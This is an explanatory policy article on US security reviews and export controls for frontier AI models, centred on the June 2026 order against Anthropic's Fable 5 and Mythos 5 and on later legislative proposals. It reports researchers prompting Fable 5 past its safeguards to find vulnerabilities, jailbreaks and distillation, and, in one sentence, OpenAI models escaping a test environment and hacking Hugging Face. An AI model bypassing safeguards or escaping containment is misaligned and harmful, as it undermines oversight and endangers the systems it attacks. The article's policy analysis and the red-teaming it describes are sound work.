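# Security reviews before powerful AI systems are shared with foreign entities

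## What a security review before foreign access involves

A security review is a government check that a developer must pass before sharing a powerful AI system with a foreign company, government or person. Suppose a US developer wants to offer its model to a bank in Paris, which would use it to look for flaws in its payment software. If the law requires a review, the developer cannot open the bank's account until a government office has weighed the risk and agreed. The office may refuse, or it may agree on conditions, such as allowing only certain staff to use the model.

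Governments have long run security reviews on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, but these reviews are new for AI models. The United States first used export controls to cut foreign access to models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to shut foreign users out of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order 18 days later. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. That benchmark moves, as the think tank Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

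A model that finds flaws in a bank's software will find them in other people's software too. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and an attacker with the same tool might exploit such weaknesses before anyone repaired them. Models may also help people carry out chemical or biological attacks. Foreign armed forces and spy agencies could use a model in their own work. Rival developers could copy it by distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. Military use and copying by rivals are concerns about foreigners in particular, whereas a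 criminal in the United States can misuse a model for cyberattacks or weapons as readily as one abroad.

### Four choices in writing the rule

Whoever drafts a security review requirement has to decide which systems it covers, which transfers trigger it, who conducts the review and what happens to a developer that goes ahead without approval.

Each choice changes the outcome for the Paris bank. The rule might cover only the developer's newest model, so the bank could get last year's model immediately. It might cover copies of the model but not online subscriptions. The reviewer might be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It might instead be a technical body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the same department and tests models under agreements with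 developers. Reviewing the bank's request would require some of an export office's skill in vetting customers and some of a technical body's skill in testing models.

Existing export law already includes several penalties. A company that makes a transfer without the required licence breaks the regulations and faces sanctions. BIS can also revoke a licence without notice, and its rules on licence applications, *Part 750*, make a licence void from the day of issue if the applicant obtained it with a false statement.

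The choices also depend on one another. A rule could cover dozens of models and still barely affect a developer that sells online access, if it applied only to transfers of copies. If it applied to every kind of use, covering a single model could be enough to close that developer's main product to most of the world.

### How a foreign customer can obtain a system

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's design and enough computing power, can run the model. If the developer sends the bank a copy, the bank can run the model in its own data centre, and the developer then has little beyond a contract to rely on. The developer cannot see what the bank's staff type, switch the model off or tell whether someone has made a second copy. The bank's engineers could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Reviewers have to make the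 right decision before the transfer because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Most customers get hosted access instead. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer sends prompts and receives answers over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API). According to Harvard Law Review, such a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can log requests, block dangerous ones and close an account. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours of the June order. But users find ways around the filters ("jailbreaks"), and a rival can, over time, train its own model to imitate the answers ("distillation"). The developer may also know little about who is using the model, because an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship.

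Foreign nationals also work for the developer. A French engineer who trains the model in San Francisco may handle the weights directly, which no paying customer does. As the engineer's employer, the developer can decide which files the engineer opens and record each use, but it cannot take back what the engineer has learned. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes that, for hosted models, a control on the weights alone would restrict the developer's own foreign staff but not ordinary foreign users. Some of those staff may be the researchers who could fix the problem that worries the government.

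An open-weight model has no customer to review, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them, including a bank in Paris. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are published. A review could still matter before publication, but refusing the bank access afterward would have no practical effect.

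### How export licensing works

Ordinary export licensing is the closest thing the United States has to a standing review procedure. BIS runs it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). No entry on the control list now covers model weights, so this hypothetical example assumes that one does and that the Paris bank wants its own copy of a model's weights.

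The developer would begin with the control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. If the developer is unsure which entry covers its model, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification, and BIS has 14 calendar days to answer.

After the exporter applies for a licence, BIS reviews the item, how the customer will use it, the reliability of every party and any intelligence it has on them. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, return it because it is incomplete or the export needs no licence, or refer it to other departments.

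The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They have 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, whose chair decides within 14 days. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee, which has 11 days to decide. The same deadlines apply to a further appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, after which a department has five days to appeal to the president. With the nine days before the referral, these stages total 90 days, the legal limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president.

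In practice a case can take longer, because time does not count while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while US officials check the foreign customer on site, or while they seek assurances from the customer's government. A delay of a few months may be tolerable for a machine tool, but it could erase much of the commercial value of a model that a newer one may soon overtake.

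If BIS approves, the licence covers only the item, uses and parties listed in the application, and the developer must tell the bank about any conditions. A licence to release technology to the bank would generally also cover the bank's permanent foreign employees at the approved site, so a Brazilian analyst in the Paris office would not need a separate licence unless a condition required it.

If BIS intends to refuse an application, it writes to the developer within five days of deciding. The letter must give the legal basis, the specific concerns as far as national security permits, and any changes that might allow approval. The developer has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind by the 45th day, the refusal becomes final, and the developer then has 45 days to appeal.

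### Exports that never leave the country, and rules for one company

One feature of this system that is central to the dispute over AI is the deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. If weights were a controlled technology, showing them to such a person in San Francisco, say a French engineer, would be an export to France even though no file crossed a border.

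The review then depends on whether the access counts as a "release". BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of it. That definition fits an engineer who opens the weights fairly well, but it fits a bank clerk who types a question into a hosted model much less well. Lawyers disagree about whether hosted access is an export at all.

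The other feature is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specific kind of transaction. According to guidance from the law firm Venable (2024), the letter identifies the items or activities that need a licence and explains how BIS will judge applications, which can range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. The requirement takes effect immediately, and a company that goes ahead without the licence violates the regulations. BIS had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

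A government worried about a particular model can act quickly by sending one company a letter that tells it which system and which transfers need approval. But the letters are confidential, so other developers and foreign customers cannot read the rule and plan for it. The public knows the wording of the June letter because Bloomberg published it four days later.

### Review before foreign access and review before any release

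A government can also review a model before anyone at home or abroad receives it. The United States has a voluntary arrangement of this kind under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which gives agencies up to 30 days with a new model. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this arrangement does not amount to licensing. Such a review examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A review before foreign access also examines the customer, because the same model might be acceptable for a French bank but not for a Russian ministry.

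The difference largely disappears when a hosted model opens to the whole world on one day. If the foreign review is still running on the morning of the launch, the developer can hold the model back from everybody, or it can launch at home and keep foreigners out. Keeping foreigners out requires knowing the nationality of every user, including the foreign students and workers who log in from American addresses. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, so an order about foreigners ended Americans' access to the models as well.

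A limit on a general release can also keep foreign customers out. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. The government approved a broad launch in early July, and until then ordinary customers had to wait wherever they lived. The limit did not single out foreign customers, but it would have affected a bank in Paris in the same way as a restriction on foreign access.

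The two reviews remain distinct when the developer deals with one identifiable recipient, as in a sale of weights to a foreign company, an agreement with a foreign government or the hiring of a foreign researcher. They are also distinct when a new foreign buyer appears for a model that has been on sale at home for months. It is hard to know how far the current American arrangement already covers such cases. The White House does not plan to publish the framework it completed under the executive order, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

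### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- 15 January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to the control list, as ECCN 4E091.
- May 2025: Under the new Trump administration, BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework.
- January 2026: The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover foreign use of American software over the internet.
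- April 2026: Anthropic announces an early version of Mythos and limits it to a few dozen organisations because of its hacking abilities.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic its letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lets a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifts the controls on both models on 30 June.
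- Early August 2026: The administration completes the voluntary framework.
- 29 September 2026: The White House presents a further executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an accord with industry. The vice president praises working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
- October 2026: China issues draft controls of its own.
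- 19 November 2026: A new BIS rule takes effect and formally removes ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main addition, a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The announcement from BIS (2026) speaks of remote access to chips and servers and does not mention access to models.
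- Early December 2026: BIS has announced no standing rule that would make the developer seek a review before it gives the Paris bank hosted access.

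## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the government's case for it

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. By Friday night, Anthropic had taken both offline everywhere in response to the Commerce Department's order.

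### Foreign access to the April preview

Officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos Preview, an earlier model than the Mythos 5 named in the June order. Anthropic had introduced the preview in April and limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme whose members look for and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the membership grew. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, and Anthropic added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The administration then approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

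The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post reported that the affair damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

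Before the June release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Accounts differ on what the US government concluded from its testing. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that the government knew the release date and did not object. Approval had no defined legal effect, because the executive order of 2 June expressly disclaims any preclearance requirement, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes.

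### Amazon's report and the letter of 12 June

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. In the week of the release, its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that the model identified software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy did so almost by chance, mentioning the finding on a call about something else. But in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

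At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Senior officials met on Friday morning. A source at Anthropic says the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that day with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. No legal order existed until Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

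"Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence.

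Lutnick gave little explanation of the danger. According to a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Harvard Law Review points out that he did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. He also did not explain why a risk tied to a few countries required a ban on every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's own staff. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the stated risk a factual basis in the public record, but that the order's worldwide reach had no precedent. Commerce's legal power to issue the order is also disputed.

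### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists consider impossible with current techniques. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly discussing a more achievable goal, a shared method for judging how dangerous any future bypass was.

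Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

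The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, even though Amazon's report concerned the safeguards of the other version, Fable 5. This makes sense if Commerce cared mostly about who was using the model. Officials could check a list of a hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic was offering Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including international ones, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

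Commerce narrowed its requirement and then dropped it. It published no decision on a licence application, so other developers have no example of how officials would judge one.

### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

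Anthropic's description is much milder. On 12 June it wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic still classed the work as routine for people who defend software.

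Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told officials, so most of the public detail comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic showed the report to.

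Anthropic also tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to repeat, and officials have not publicly contradicted the results.

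An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic was comparing what Fable 5 had produced in Amazon's tests, whereas the official was comparing what the models could do without safeguards. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with a set of filters added, and by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

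The two sides therefore disagree about what one narrow bypass implies about the filters as a whole. Anthropic had set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It thought Amazon's technique had reached only into this safety margin, and nobody had found a "universal" bypass that would unlock a wide range of attacks. Officials seem to have read the same finding as a sign that the filters could fail. Neither reading is absurd, and Anthropic itself had said at launch that people would probably find universal bypasses eventually.

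### What the government asked for first

A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Politico reported that White House officials were baffled because they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb.

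People close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. One told Politico that there was never any begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". Another source told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says it is "absolutely false" that Amodei was at a wellness retreat when officials first called.

They do agree on the main sequence of events. The government asked Anthropic to take the model down before it sent the letter, and Anthropic did not do so that afternoon. Even Politico's sources in the administration say that Amodei asked for more time and information. The remaining dispute is over whether officials told him enough about the threat to make the request fair, and whether they offered him the option of repairing the safeguards while the model stayed online.

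### What Anthropic changed

During the 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. However, the system also flagged ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models, and their safeguards, when the models materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It said it would quickly tell officials about significant bypasses of those safeguards, set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing.

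It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but Lutnick did not define the word. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. That makes the new classifier a less convincing explanation for the government's change of mind, although strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs closing.

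### The argument for acting first

Officials have made their case in posts, interviews and testimony, and some export lawyers have added to it. The first argument is about speed. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy raised his concern. The "is informed" letter took about one day, far less than the 90 days allowed for a licence decision or the time it usually takes to write a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications go through (S&P Global, 2026).

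The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless states the logic in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later." The reasoning depends on one possible mistake being easier to reverse than the other. If the government blocks a safe model, the developer loses some weeks of sales and its customers lose some weeks of use before the developer turns the model back on. If the government waits and the model proves dangerous, a foreign intelligence service may already have used it to find a way into a power company's network. The developer can close the account but cannot take back the answers, so even hosted access can do irreversible harm.

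Secrecy is another reason to leave the decision with officials. Publishing a working bypass would help attackers, and what an agency knows about a foreign service's plans for a model may come from sources it has to protect. Officials told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Critics of the order accept part of the argument for secrecy. Four House members who questioned Lutnick offered to hold a classified meeting, and a group of senators who wrote in August allowed for a classified annex to the reply.

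The government can also argue that fixed rules quickly go out of date. When Keith Self, a Republican congressman, asked about regulation, Kessler answered that he did not think more of it "equates to more national security". The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration until the national security apparatus was "hardened enough". Because that threshold depends on the state of the country's defences, it could be lifted as agencies repair their systems, whereas a number written into a regulation would stay until somebody amended it. The government's one earlier attempt at a fixed rule gives this argument some support. The control-list entry of January 2025 covered model weights, but by June 2026 officials were worried about the filters on a hosted model whose weights had never left the developer.

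Discretion also gives the government leverage over developers reluctant to cooperate. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On this view, the executive order can remain voluntary because developers know from the letter that BIS can restrict their models. Sacks, however, denied that the purpose was to control the industry more broadly.

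The government's case is most persuasive on speed and irreversible harm, and few critics reject those arguments. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators who asked for public standards also wanted the government to be able to act quickly when genuine risks arise. The arguments about secrecy and rules going out of date are weaker, because they support keeping some evidence and some technical thresholds out of a public regulation but don't show that officials should have no written test.

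### What the speed achieved

The order cut off users' access within five hours of the letter, but it is much harder to say what harm it prevented. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result, and in their public accounts officials cited no attack or foreign service that had used the model.

If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have repeated everything in Amazon's report with models that stayed on the market. In that case, the order's benefit was protection against broader bypasses that nobody had yet found. That protection had some value, given what the underlying model could do, but it addressed a possible danger rather than one Amazon had demonstrated. The order was also highly disruptive, because the letter applied to every use of the models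 by a foreigner and the resulting shutdown took a security tool away from defenders.

The clearest gain was in bargaining, since Anthropic had a new classifier and a list of commitments ready within 18 days. It might have produced the classifier anyway, because it had strong commercial reasons to fix a publicised flaw, but the letter very probably sped up the work.

The government took about a day to impose the controls but two weeks to readmit even a list of vetted American institutions. The case for acting first depends on officials being able to undo a mistaken block easily. In June they could lift the block only after negotiations, and they had not published their conditions for lifting it.

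### What the missing standard cost

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, what would lead the department to lift the controls, and who would decide. A developer would need most of those answers to know whether its next model was at risk of similar controls.

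During the talks, officials reportedly went from wanting guardrails that nobody could bypass to accepting a classifier that stops one technique nearly every time, along with a set of promises. An outsider cannot tell whether they had come to think the danger was smaller, accepted that their first demand was impossible, or regained confidence in the company. Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, the same standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer. The government has not applied that standard to every developer or published a different one.

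The episode may also discourage candour by giving developers and testers a reason to say less, though there is no evidence yet that they have become quieter. Amazon reported a flaw, as security researchers ought to, and the product became unavailable the next day. Anthropic had warned the public about the power of its models, and its critics used those warnings against it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company describing its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

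A written standard need not have slowed the government down. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials could have gone through those points in an afternoon. Amazon's finding would score low on the first two if Anthropic's account is correct, but high on both if the account in Fox Business is. Amodei would then have known during those calls which claim he had to disprove, though the scores would not have settled who was right.

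Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the temporary controls were a step toward objective, government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). A month later, the senators were still asking the administration what standards it used.

### Whether the Pentagon dispute played a part

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" unless the contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's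 designation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

Some people saw the June order as a continuation of the administration's earlier actions against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the order and writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

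Sacks said the earlier feuds had nothing to do with the order, and several facts support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. Bessent and Cairncross, who led the talks, had been meeting with Amodei since April, and both sides called the meetings productive. The NSA's concern about foreign access grew out of the Glasswing list. The government also dropped the controls after 18 days, while Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon in court, which would be unlikely if it were set on punishing the company.

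Distrust of Anthropic did affect the decision, whatever its origin. "They screwed us," one official told Axios, adding that the company had made the wrong choice at every point. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main problem was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Kessler gave Congress a different reason, the risk of the models spreading. A reviewer can sensibly consider whether a developer is willing to fix a flaw, but Lutnick's letter gave foreign military intelligence as the grounds for the order, and applying for a licence would not resolve a complaint about the company's attitude.

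Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so officials were not concerned only about Anthropic. OpenAI agreed and received no public order. The administration would say that Anthropic could have been treated the same way if it had taken Fable 5 down when officials first called.

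## The case for a review set out in statute

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department sent its letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. After the order, several lawyers and policy researchers argued for something similar. They accept that officials may have to stop a model quickly, but they want Congress to set the grounds in advance, make officials give their reasons and let the developer challenge them.

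### Four proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a set amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

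The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay offers lawmakers several versions of those measures. In one, the agency could act only if the required assessments were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion of the danger would not be enough, so Amazon's warning could not have led straight to an order on 12 June. The risk would have had to appear in an assessment first. Another version would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with provisional measures available in an emergency.

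Rozenshtein, the law professor, is less specific. He thinks the June order had a plausible legal basis, but argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off as security assets, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. He leaves open whether there should be a licensing system.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress is most worried about abuse. He accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and that a president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. He would require disclosure and court review of any such restriction, and perhaps give Congress a way to override it. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority the president used, including export controls, and would also protect open-weight models.

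The most detailed plan comes from Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Martijn Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants a new agency built around CAISI to spend 30 days reviewing each frontier model before release. The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

- For a narrow bypass of the safeguards, the developer would patch the flaw and monitor use. The Paris bank would probably notice nothing.
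- If the model gave attackers a moderate amount of help, the developer could release it on conditions, such as narrower access and more logging. The bank might have to name the staff who use it.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency would restrict access temporarily until the developer had fixed them.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

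For a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have its own test results and would need to check only one new claim. That fits the June case fairly well, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and Amazon had reported a specific technique.

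None of the four proposals is mainly about foreign entities. Amodei's list of risks leaves out use by foreign armed forces and copying by rival developers, so his evaluators would treat a bank in Paris the same as a bank in Ohio. A law like the one he proposes could make a separate foreign review unnecessary for dangers that come from the model itself, but it would not specify which foreign customers officials should refuse.

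### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills that would create emergency powers over AI models. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead its *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). That week OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

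| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, deploying or internally using a model | A "covered incident" that has already happened outside testing |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
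| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable | No expiry date |
| How the developer can object | Hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the request; court review after a final order | Petition to the department within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days; appeals court petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million per day |
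| Foreign access | No separate rule, but an order may target "categories of persons" | No separate rule, but an order may suspend particular accounts or users |

Both bills would let a secretary intervene once a danger had appeared, and the FRONTIER Act would add regular outside assessments of the largest developers. But neither would make the developer ask permission before opening the Paris bank's account.

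The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A foreign army's use of a model would count only if it created a risk of that kind and size, and copying by a Chinese rival would almost never count.

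The word "imminent" restricts less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a secretary could argue that any such risk is present as soon as the model is on sale. Anthropic would also have found it hard to rely on its main defence in June, that competing models could find the same flaws, because the definition excludes only information that people can find in similar form from sources other than AI models. Anthropic could still have argued that help offered by several public models was already publicly available.

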